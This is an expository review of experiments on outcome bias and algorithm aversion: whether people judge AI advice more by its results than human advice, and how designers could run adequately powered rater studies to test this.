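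Of these studies, this one is closest to a trained rater's work, because the supervisors judged someone's reasoning in a field they knew well. But it tests outcome bias less cleanly than a gamble does, because the trainees had made a real mistake by ignoring the second diagnosis, and the cases left the supervisors to judge how likely that diagnosis was. A bad ending may have made the missed diagnosis seem more likely than it was, which would be hindsight bias. Still, a fair judge would also have marked down the trainee whose patient recovered, since that trainee had taken the same risk.

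Pilots show a similar pattern. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) asked 60 pilots qualified to fly by instruments to judge other pilots' decisions about the weather. In one of the four scenarios, according to a news report on the study (Dolan, 2024, *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*), a pilot continued an approach although the radar showed heavy rain ahead. The flight either landed safely or met a downdraft that forced an emergency manoeuvre.

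After a good ending, pilots rated the decision as better and less risky, and said they would have been more likely to make it themselves. The change in perceived risk means that the ending altered their view of the odds as well as the decision, so the study can't separate outcome bias from hindsight bias as the gambles did.

Experience did not clearly protect pilots from the effect, which appeared both in those with more than 2,000 hours in command and in those with fewer. But the study included only 60 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

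### Testing people who rate AI advice

These numbers don't apply directly to paid raters of AI output. Participants in the studies above judged human decision makers, and other experiments test whether people would judge an AI more by its results than they would a human. Most participants in the studies above read a short story, often about life and death, and gave a single score with little guidance. Paid raters may work through hundreds of long answers under detailed guidelines, with someone checking their work. Practice and guidelines could weaken the effect, while fatigue could strengthen it. Many raters also choose between two answers instead of scoring one, and a gap in scores isn't enough to work out how many of those choices would change.

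In the stories, every rater also learns the result, whereas raters of AI advice often don't know it. A large bias does little damage to a set of ratings if only one rater in a hundred knows the result. Another weakness of imaginary cases is that the judge has nothing at stake, which some experiments address by having participants invest real money.

The best way to learn how a particular group of raters behaves is to run the test on them, and the main practical question is how many are needed. For two groups of different people, the approximate number in each group is

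n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 sets the test's false alarm rate at the usual 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of the chosen size in four out of five experiments. For a *d* of 0.5, the formula gives 62.7 raters per group. Correcting for having to estimate the spread from the data raises this to 64 per group, or 128 in all.

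Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of raters needed to detect it. A *d* of 0.4, close to what Vives and colleagues found, requires about 100 raters per group, and a *d* of 0.2 requires 394. A test with 64 per group would detect a true *d* of 0.4 only about 61% of the time, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the raters are fair. The margin of error at that size is about 0.35 either way, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a *d* of 0.3.

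The sample size is the number of raters, not the number of ratings, because ten ratings from one harsh rater are not equivalent to ratings from ten people. But a designer can get more information from each rater by copying the Dutch study, in which everyone judged several cases, half with good endings and half with bad, and which cases ended well varied from person to person. Van Sassen and colleagues calculated that 52 supervisors would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect with this design. Using several cases also guards against relying on one decision that happens to show an unusually large or small effect.

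A third group that rates the advice without seeing any result would provide a baseline for the first two. If its average rating matched the average after a win, the designer would know that losses lowered ratings and that wins did not raise them.

The test is most informative when raters see the cases during their ordinary work, with their usual guidelines and screen. Raters who know they are being tested for outcome bias will probably be more careful than usual, and the Dutch supervisors did not know the purpose of their study until afterwards. If the advice concerns a gamble like option B, the designer can make a real draw for each rater and report the result instead of inventing one. At B's odds, about 60% of the raters would read about a loss, so the groups would be unequal and the test would need slightly more people.

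## Testing whether AI is judged more by results than people are

If people judge an AI by its results about as much as they judge a person, studies of how people judge human decision makers are a safer guide to ratings of AI advice. A developer who only wants to know whether results sway the ratings of one system needs only the test with one message and two endings. The comparison with humans matters when someone scores human and AI advice against each other. If a loss lowers the AI's rating by two points and the human's by one, the AI will look worse even when both gave the same advice.

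### Two sources and two results

An experiment can answer this question with four groups of raters, or cells. Everyone reads the same recommendation of option B. A random half learn that it came from a human adviser, and the rest that it came from an AI. Within each half, some learn that B earned 150 points and others that it earned none. The table shows invented average ratings on a ten-point scale, with two possible sets of ratings for the AI.

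| Adviser | After a win | After a loss | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| AI, first possibility | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| AI, second possibility | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In both possibilities the AI scores 6 after a loss, one point below the human. In the first, raters also mark it down by a point after a win, so they think less of the AI whatever happens. Only in the second does the result matter more for the AI. Someone who compared the two advisers after losses alone could not tell these possibilities apart. The quantity to measure is therefore the difference between the two result effects:

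(AI after a win − AI after a loss) − (human after a win − human after a loss).

It is zero in the first possibility and one point in the second. Statisticians call it an interaction, and it is hard to measure precisely because all four averages contain chance error. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each cell has n people, the variance of the interaction is 4σ²/n, twice that of a single result effect. With the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number of people needed in each cell is

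n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D²,

where D is the interaction in standard deviations. For a D of 0.25 the formula gives 502 per cell, or about 2,000 people in all.

An interaction of that size would matter in practice. Toubia and colleagues found a result effect of about 0.60 standard deviations for a human physician, so if the effect for an AI were 0.85, luck would change its ratings over 40% more. An experiment with 50 people per cell would have about an 85% chance of detecting a result effect of 0.60 for either source on its own, but only a 14% chance of detecting the difference between the two effects. It would therefore usually find outcome bias for both sources and no significant difference between them, whether or not the AI's effect was really 40% larger.

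### Rewarding a person who used an algorithm

Ismagilova and Ploner come closest to this design with real money, and they conclude that outcome bias is present whether a person or an algorithm makes the investment choice. Ismagilova (2023) describes the experiment in an earlier account, in *Human technology interaction*. The 901 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, included 100 in a preliminary session. In the main experiment, one participant, the principal, entrusted money to another, the agent. The agent either decided how much of it to put into an investment that usually lost money but gained on average, or left that decision to an algorithm. The algorithm picked at random from the amounts that people had chosen in the preliminary session, so it had no special skill.

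The principal could then add up to 50 points to the agent's pay or take up to 50 away. In one condition, 200 principals decided before learning the result, and in the other, 200 decided afterwards. The principals knew how much the agent or algorithm had invested, and beyond that only chance affected the result, so the result was no evidence about the quality of the choice.

Knowing the result still changed the rewards. Principals gave an average of 20.6 points when they did not know the result, 32.4 after a success and 11.4 after a failure. The next table splits these averages by who chose the amount, using the coefficients from Ismagilova's regression.

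| Who chose the amount | Result unknown | After success | After failure | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 22.0 | 33.5 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| The algorithm | 19.3 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 22.4 |

Ismagilova expected the result to have a larger effect when agents chose for themselves, because they would then bear more responsibility. The effect was instead 2.7 points larger when the algorithm chose, but this difference could easily be chance. The regression coefficients comparing the two sources are −0.6 points for success and 2.1 for failure, with standard errors of 7.5 and 5.3. Combining them gives a standard error of about 7.8 for the difference, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points smaller to 18 points larger with the algorithm.

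That range is so wide that it is barely useful, given that the whole result effect is about 21 points. The standard errors imply that only about 54 principals in the total sample saw a success, split almost evenly between the two sources. An interaction of 0.25 standard deviations would be about 6 points here, and the experiment had roughly a 12% chance of detecting it. The chance would have reached 80% only for an interaction of about 22 points, which is about as large as the outcome bias itself. The experiment is good evidence that using an algorithm does not eliminate outcome bias, but weak evidence that the bias is equally strong with and without one.

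Ismagilova also suggests that principals treated agents more leniently after large losses if the algorithm had made the choice. When everything had been invested and lost, the average reward estimated by the regression was −17.5 points for agents who chose for themselves and 13.3 for those who delegated. But when three-quarters had been invested and lost, the order was reversed, with 10 points for agents who chose and −13 for those who delegated. Only 32 and 41 principals faced these two levels of loss across all conditions, so the pattern may well be noise.

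The main obstacle to applying this experiment to AI advice is that principals rewarded the agent and never the algorithm, which a larger sample would not change. A principal may blame an agent for the agent's own decision to delegate as well as for the loss. Agents also chose whether to delegate, so the experiment did not assign the source at random. The principal's own money was at stake, so a higher reward after a win might partly reflect a wish to share good fortune.

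The principals' survey answers fit the idea that, after a failure, they blamed the agent's choice, whatever it was. They tended to agree that they would have paid more if the agent had done the opposite, both when the agent had used the algorithm and when the agent had chosen without it.

### Shifting blame to a machine

A smaller laboratory experiment seems to show that algorithms protect the people who use them. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), 149 people at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. They then decided whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. The substitute was a fellow participant for 76 of them and a program as accurate as the people in the room for the other 73. A random draw picked one of the ten puzzles, and the participant whose pay was at stake received the money only if the answer to that puzzle was right.

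Everyone also set a reward or penalty of up to 40 units (€4) for the person who had made this decision on their behalf. They set one for each of the four combinations of delegating or not and success or failure, before learning which applied.

After a failure, people gave an average of 13.0 units to someone who had delegated to the machine and 8.5 to someone who had relied on their own answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). When the delegation was to another participant instead, the averages were 8.3 and 7.3, and the difference was not significant. *Hiding Behind Machines* concludes that people can shed blame more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

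Delegating softened the response to failure by 4.4 units with a machine and 1.0 with a person. The difference between those figures has a p-value of about 0.2, calculated from the published p-values, so chance could easily explain it. The two results therefore do not establish that delegating has a larger effect with a machine, even if one effect is significant and the other is not.

After a success, people also gave more to those who delegated to the machine (27.0 units) than to those who delegated to a person (20.9 units). Subtracting the rewards after failure leaves a result effect of 14.0 units with a machine and 12.7 with a person. So there is no sign in this experiment that using a machine reduced outcome bias, even though the machine's users received more after a failure. This matches the pattern in the first invented AI row, except that here the machine raised both scores instead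 of lowering them.

### Judging machines that cause harm

In both of those experiments, a person made the final decision and received the reward. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the machine itself. Their 5,904 American participants read short stories in which either a human or a machine did the same thing, such as digging up a grave by accident or rejecting job applicants unfairly.

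One of the stories varies both who makes a decision and how it turns out, with known odds. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the town for certain. On average, both options save the same number of people. Some participants read that the full evacuation succeeded, others that it failed, and others that half the town was saved for certain. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version.

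When the evacuation failed, participants liked the politician more than the algorithm and rated the politician's decision as more morally right. They also rated the algorithm's action as more harmful, although the death toll was the same. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people credit a politician with trying to do the right thing but see a failed algorithm as defective.

But participants also preferred the politician by a wide margin when the evacuation succeeded. They judged the two almost equally only when half the town was saved for certain. Participants therefore seem to have objected to an algorithm risking lives, whether or not the evacuation succeeded. Hidalgo and colleagues compare the politician with the algorithm separately for each outcome but do not test whether the outcome affected judgments of the algorithm more. With about 175 people per group, that test would have a margin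 of error of about 0.3 standard deviations.

Their best-known conclusion, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, comes from a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses to many stories. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was, and the researchers put the answers on scales from 0 to 1. The model then predicts wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I):

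W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I) + a constant.

The last coefficient, b₃, allows harm to count for more when an action seems intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the equation separately for machines and humans.

| Who acted | Harm (b₁) | Intention (b₂) | Harm × intention (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

When an action is purely accidental (I = 0), going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.345 to the judged wrongness of a machine's action but only 0.182 to that of a human's. When the action is fully intentional, the same change adds 0.648 for the machine and 0.695 for the human. Harm affects judgements of machines more than judgements of humans until intention reaches about 0.78, above which the order reverses.

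If the model is right, an unlucky loss on option B would hurt an AI's reputation more than a person's, because the loss is an accident. But H is the participant's own rating of harm, not a randomly assigned result, and it can depend on who acted, as it did in the tsunami story. Someone who already disapproves of a machine may give it high scores for both harm and wrongness, which would make harm look more influential than it is. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their approach a "heroic assumption". The stories also differ in much more than their harm, and participants judged humans more severely than machines in several stories about unfair treatment.

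The slogan also overstates the model's result. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo writes that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. But the coefficient of 0.303 means that intent does affect those judgements, though less than it affects judgements of humans.

In a follow-up, *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested whether the difference depends on what people think a machine can do. They analysed answers from 625 people in the United Kingdom about nine stories, including the failed evacuation. The main character, Alice, was either a human or one of four machines, whose descriptions varied in agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel).

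Harm affected judgments of wrongness less when the machine had more agency. At the median rating of intention (0.2), going from no harm to extreme harm increased the wrongness of an action by 0.38 for a low-agency machine, 0.28 for a high-agency machine and 0.25 for a human. Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also report that intention mattered more when machines had more agency, but their simplified equation omits a coefficient that works in the opposite direction. Including it removes the difference at the median level of harm.

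An AI that explains its reasons and plans may therefore be judged more like a person than a bare "algorithm" would be. This is a guess, because neither team studied advice. Their participants made moral judgements about harm, whereas a rater judges how good a recommendation was. Someone can think a machine's action was terrible because people died and still agree that the odds favoured it.

Other moral judgements do not fit the slogan closely. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story in which an employee, a company or a robot uses a fertiliser that can pollute the groundwater. In some versions, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. In others, a dry season leaves many people sick. The weather is a good way to vary luck because nobody in the story controls it.

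Whether the employee, company or robot knew about the pollution explained about ten times as much of the variation in wrongness ratings as the harm did. The effect of the harm differed by who had acted (p = 0.002), but the difference was small, and Stuart and Kneer thought it deserved little attention. Because the test also included the company, a significant result does not by itself mean that people treated the robot differently from the employee. Each of the story's twelve versions had only about 43 readers.

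Research on bail decisions is closer to the case of advice because some of the humans and AIs in it only advised the judge. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that people blamed AIs and humans to a similar degree, both as advisers and as decision makers. But in one of its two studies, participants praised human decision makers more than AI ones. If people give an AI less credit than a person but the same blame, good results will improve its reputation less, and results could even affect judgments of the AI less than judgments of the person.

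### Favourable allocations and wrong marks

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a field experiment with 329 students at a German university who were waiting to receive topics for their courses. The lecturer said either that the lecturer would allocate the topics or that an AI would, but the same matching procedure allocated them every time. Students then rated how favourable their topic was to them, how fair the process was, how much they trusted it, and how satisfied or outraged they felt.

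Students who liked their topic gave much better ratings, whether they thought a lecturer or an AI had allocated it. Esch and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. For fairness, the data were about 11 times as probable under a model in which liking the topic had the same effect for lecturers and AI as under one in which the effect differed. For trust, they were about 8 times as probable. This is better evidence of no difference than a non-significant result would be, although a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the researchers expected.

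This study measured results by each student's opinion of their own topic. The researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random, so a student who distrusted the process may have rated the topic lower for that reason. A topic that suits nobody's preferences is also a fair reason to criticise an allocation, unlike bad luck in a gamble. Little in a course depends on the topic, and Esch and colleagues suggest testing whether the decision maker matters when results are very unfavourable. Their experiment suggests that small disappointments do not turn students against an AI in particular, but it provides little evidence about serious losses.

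A study of teachers in Greece found that they judged AI less harshly than people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a suggested mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, more than 1,300 teachers took part.

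When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI. The label made no detectable difference when the suggested mark was too lenient. Over half of the effect for harsh marks was statistically linked to the teachers' belief that the AI was more able and more responsible. Silicon Canals, a news site, points out that the researchers asked about these beliefs only after the marking, so the teachers may have been explaining marks they had already given.

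A careful teacher could have seen from the student's work that the mark was wrong, without waiting for any result. The experiment therefore measures over-reliance rather than reactions to luck, and the harsh and lenient marks are two kinds of fault, not a good and a bad result. It does show that "people are harder on AI" is too simple. The same person might accept an AI's faulty advice too readily and then judge the AI too severely once a loss has drawn attention to the fault.

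### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from who receives the blame. If people blame a machine for a failure, they may put less blame on the person who used it, so *Hiding Behind Machines* and Hidalgo and colleagues could both be right. But no experiment here measured blame for the machine and its user together, and blame does not always shift towards the machine. In another set of stories, Hidalgo and colleagues described advertisements that caused public outrage. Participants held the company more responsible, relative to the designer of the advertisement, when the designer was an AI. A company can pass some of the blame to a human designer more easily than to software.

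At work, a manager who scores an employee's decision to follow an AI is in the same position as Ismagilova and Ploner's principals, while a rater who scores the AI's answer is closer to the readers of the tsunami story. Findings about one don't establish how the other will judge.

The studies also disagree because some compare humans and machines only after bad results. A lower score for the machine then looks like outcome bias even if the machine would also have scored lower after a success. The tsunami story and the logic puzzles both look different once the good results are included. The experiments with random results are too small to detect a moderate interaction, so their failure to find one does not contradict the larger body of moral judgements.

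The most defensible starting assumption is that results sway judgements of both AI and people. The direction and size of any difference are still unknown.

### Running the comparison on AI advice

None of these experiments gave people an AI's full reasoning and verified odds, and then varied only whether the recommended gamble won or lost. To compare AI with people, a designer could collect advice from human experts and an AI on the same gambles and keep the cases where both recommend the same option for the same reasons. Raters would see the same wording whether the advice was labeled as human or AI, and both labels would be true. Raters should again be asked about the quality of the recommendation, since blame, reward and trust can each change for other reasons.

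The study can use fewer than 2,000 people if each rater judges two different cases from the same source, one that won and one that lost, as the Dutch medical supervisors did. The comparison then uses the gap between each person's two ratings, which removes the effect of some people being harsher than others. Detecting an interaction of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 502 × (1 − r) raters per source, where r is the correlation between a person's two ratings. If r is 0.5, that is 251 per source, or about 500 people in all.

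Whatever the design, the report should give the estimated interaction with its margin of error. An estimate of zero with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations would justify treating human and AI advice alike, but the same estimate with a margin of 0.6 would be too imprecise to justify this.

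## Tracking whether operators drop a system after it errs

A developer can see the low score an unhappy rater gives, but an unhappy operator may simply stop asking for advice. To find out whether errors cause operators to stop, researchers have to compare people who have seen the system err with people who haven't, and check whether a human's errors have the same effect. Dietvorst and colleagues did both in the five experiments that introduced the term "algorithm aversion".

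### Betting on a model or a person

In three of the experiments, 921 people in a university laboratory played the role of a business school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built on hundreds of past students made predictions from the same details. In the other two experiments, 1,446 people online predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

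The practice round covered 15 students or 10 states, and those who practised learned the true answer each time. In four of the experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see only the human forecasts during practice, to see only the model's, to see both, or to skip the practice. Everyone then chose whether the human's forecasts or the model's would set their bonus in a paid round. In the first experiment, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth.

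The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was an earlier participant. In another, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied the payment rule instead.

| | Students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average miss | 22–23 percentiles | 4.3–4.5 ranks |
| Humans' average miss | 27–29 percentiles | 8.3–8.9 ranks |
| Humans' extra error | 15–29% | 90–97% |
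| Correlation of model's forecasts with the truth | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of humans' forecasts with the truth | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The model was the better option in every condition, but people who had watched it forecast were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had watched both forecasters, although 610 of those 741 had seen the model make smaller errors than the human. The published test statistics imply that, compared with people who had not seen the model forecast, they chose it less often by at most 41 percentage points in the first student experiment and 16 in the larger airline experiment. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only people who had seen the model outperform the human, the difference was still statistically significant in three of four experiments.

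Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Confidence in the model fell significantly in all four experiments that tested this, while confidence in the human fell significantly in only one. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 on a five-point scale if they had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 if they had.

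The choice also depended on how people saw the alternative. When participants were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, they trusted the model about as much as under stricter rules, but they trusted themselves more and chose the model less often. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although this compares separate experiments. An operator whose own judgement the system might replace may therefore drop it sooner than a manager who is choosing between two advisers.

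### Errors that the model could not avoid

Much of the model's error on the student task was probably unavoidable. A correlation of 0.53 means its forecasts accounted for about 28% of the variation in students' success (0.53² ≈ 0.28). Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would have missed by about 25 percentiles on average. The model did only slightly better than that, and the participants did worse. A better model might have removed some of the error, but not the part due to later luck.

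The model came within 5 percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, so someone who watched 15 of its forecasts would typically have seen about 12 that were too far off to earn a bonus. Like option B, the model was the best choice available even though it usually failed.

Participants had expected the model to be much more accurate than it was. In the first experiment, those who skipped the practice guessed that the model would be within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer to the truth, so their loss of confidence was partly a correction. Most people who had seen the model perform still made the costly mistake of betting on the human, even though those who had watched both forecasters put the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32% on average.

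A fall in operators' confidence is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion. An overseer has to know whether operators are now giving up a better adviser for a worse one.

### How well the finding has held up

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, presented in 2026) reports four experiments on whether it matters how obvious a mistake is. In one, people used a predictive model on an estimation task, and in another they used a large language model on a reasoning task. In both, a blatant mistake put people off more than an equally wrong answer that was harder to spot.

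People avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same mistake. This weakens the idea that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms, at least for obvious mistakes. A direct replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to algorithm aversion in that study too. In another experiment, increasing participants' expertise weakened their reaction to such mistakes. Operators who know a field well may therefore be less likely to abandon a system over one blatant mistake.

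*Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) found no algorithm aversion. Young adults tied their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns, had no strong preference about whether the manager or the algorithm earned them, and did not lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the manager after errors. But they had trouble separating skill from luck, which slowed their move to the algorithm. On a usage chart, that delay could look just like a dislike of machines, but it would call for a different response.

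In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) kept the record of results the same and changed only its source. Their 900 online participants each saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and after each sequence decided whether to count on the next result being a success. Some participants believed the sequences came from an AI's stock predictions, some from a human forecaster's, and some from dice.

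People had higher expectations after a run of mostly successes than after its mirror image of mostly failures. The difference was largest for the human forecaster, smaller for the AI and smallest for the dice. This is evidence against the idea that people lose faith in algorithms faster than in humans, which predicts that a bad record would matter more for the AI. People reacted similarly to streaks from the AI and the human, but expected the dice to reverse.

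Participants were then told that they had done well or badly at this task and chose an AI or a human for a final round. Those told they had done badly were no more likely to turn away from the AI than from the human. However, the feedback was about their own decisions to rely on a forecaster, so the study is a weaker test of whether people abandon an adviser whose advice has failed.

Judging an answer may also differ from choosing an adviser. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to mark answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect, with the answers attributed to either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans. A team could therefore find no bias against AI in its ratings and still have operators who stop using the system after it errs.

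People seem less willing to use an algorithm when the stakes are high, even if it has not made an error. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm for particularly important decisions, although it was recognisably better than a human expert. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found a similar drop when a decision carried a risk of loss. An overseer who sees low use in the most serious cases should therefore check whether use was already low before the algorithm erred.

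### Wanting to be exactly right

Some people prefer human judgement because it seems more likely to be exactly right, even if it is worse on average. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* reports nine studies with 4,820 participants and attributes this preference to "diminishing sensitivity" to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 bothers people more than the difference between a miss of 10 and a miss of 12.

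For example, suppose a person's displeasure is the square root of the miss. A model that always misses by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half has a larger average miss, 5. But the human causes an average displeasure of only about 1.6, so this person will choose the human.

Uncertainty makes people more reluctant to use algorithms, because even the best possible one will rarely be exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which the algorithm always used the best possible strategy and the researchers varied how unpredictable the task was. The less predictable the task, the more often people chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst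 and Bharti concluded that better technology alone will not persuade people to use algorithms in unpredictable fields.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, extends the idea with 16 more studies. In one illustration, a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and a most common value of 5. Predicting 3.2 minimizes the average squared error, even though that prediction can never be exactly right. Participants in his studies tended to predict the most common value rather than the average.

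These studies concern forecasts, but the same preference could affect advice about gambles. If option A pays out four times in five, and option B pays out twice in five but has the higher average payoff, an operator who counts how often the advice "was right" would prefer an adviser that picks A. That operator might drop a system that recommends B without overreacting to any particular loss. Showing the operator that B has the higher average might not change that preference, since the operator may already know it.

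### Operators with their own money at stake

Operators may use a system for years, much longer than the few minutes over which laboratory studies observe choices. The publisher's summary *New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) describes a study by Ge, Zheng and colleagues of a leading peer-to-peer lending company, where individuals fund other people's loans. Lenders could pick loans themselves or use a robo-adviser, a program that helps people invest. They tended to adjust how much they used it based on its recent results, which often led to worse performance. Zheng attributes the extra losses to lenders being "too reactive".

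The company did not randomly assign lenders to react more or less, so those who reacted most may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat every change in use as learning. A few recent loans are weak evidence of a program's quality, and a lender who leaves after a bad run may miss better results later.

*Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) has better evidence on what keeps clients from leaving. It covers about 55,000 clients of a service run by Vanguard, the investment company where Greig worked. An algorithm managed each client's portfolio, and a human adviser explained the plan and helped with matters such as tax. Vanguard matched new clients with advisers mainly by who was free, so the assignment was close to random.

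The researchers divided the advisers into two groups by how many of their other clients had stayed with the service. They then compared how often clients quit after months when the stock market rose and after months when it fell.

| Human adviser's record of keeping clients | Quit per month after a rise | Quit per month after a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| Above the median | 0.28% | 0.30% |

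Clients with an adviser from the weaker group were 37% more likely to quit after a fall, while a fall made almost no difference to clients with an adviser from the stronger group. The human advisers had virtually no influence on the portfolios, so better investments can't explain the gap. After three years, 90.6% of clients with the stronger advisers were still using the service, compared with 86.8% of the others.

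A falling market is a fairly good proxy for bad luck, because market movements and the share of each portfolio held in stocks explained most of the variation in returns. But Greig and colleagues had no comparison group with human-managed portfolios, and some clients may have quit to get out of stocks, whoever was managing their money. The study therefore shows that human support can reduce quitting after bad results, but it doesn't show that clients treated the algorithm more harshly than they would have treated a person.

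Clients who had used the service for longer reacted less to bad markets. Greig and colleagues interpret this as learning, since experienced clients already have a good idea of what the algorithm can do. Alternatively, the clients who react most strongly to a fall may quit early, leaving calmer people in the experienced group. An overseer who looks only at current users could likewise conclude that operators grow more tolerant, when the intolerant ones have left.

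### Why a dropped system stays dropped

The mathematical model in Greig and colleagues' paper assumes that clients learn about the service only while they use it and can never return once they leave. Real operators can return, but someone who has stopped using a system may see nothing that would change their mind. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

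The effect can lead a group of operators to underrate a system even if each of them remembers the results perfectly. Suppose 1,000 operators each try a system whose recommendations succeed 70% of the time. Those whose first recommendation fails stop using it, and the others try one more recommendation.

| What the operator saw | Operators | Success rate they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then stopped | 300 | 0% |
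| Success, then failure | 210 | 50% |
| Two successes | 490 | 100% |

The success rates these operators saw average 59.5%, more than ten points below the true rate. If the 300 had also taken a second recommendation, the average would have been 70%. Counting recommendations instead of operators removes the distortion, since 1,190 of the 1,700 recommendations, or 70%, succeeded. A survey that asks each operator how often the system works can therefore give a lower figure than an accurate log.

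More patient operators, who quit only after two failures in a row, can make the same mistake. About half of them will have dropped this system within ten recommendations. About 86% would drop a system that succeeds only half the time, so the rule does help people avoid poor advisers. But mistakenly dropping a good system is harder to correct than mistakenly keeping a poor one, because the operator stops seeing results that could reveal the mistake.

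Operators who stop using a system still learn how well they do alone. In Filiz's *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, people predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. They could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, and they usually did much worse when they relied on intuition. With feedback after every round and money at stake, they became better at judging their own ability and less averse to the algorithm.

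Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, ran an artificial stock market for three weeks. They found that whether people adopted a trading algorithm depended mainly on how successful they had been when they traded on their own compared with when it traded for them.

People who do badly on their own don't always turn to a machine, though. Ge and colleagues found that lenders who had more defaults on loans they picked themselves were less likely to adopt the robo-adviser. An overseer therefore can't rely on operators to return to a system when they see that they do badly without it. It is safer to keep recording what the system would have recommended, so there are new results to show operators.

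### Accepting advice that is wrong

An operator who never drops a system may be ignoring its faults, so an overseer also needs to measure over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tried to measure both errors in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

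Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, all the identifying features were at least partly visible, so a careful participant could detect wrong advice.

| Response to AI advice in the easier rounds | Public | Cadets |
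|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Both rows show percentages of all the rounds analysed. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the public followed it 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' training may explain their better judgement, but they may also have been more used to AI, because they took part in 2025 and the public in 2022.

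Kahn and colleagues call the second row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Sticking to that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice if none were excluded, and they analysed 1,592.

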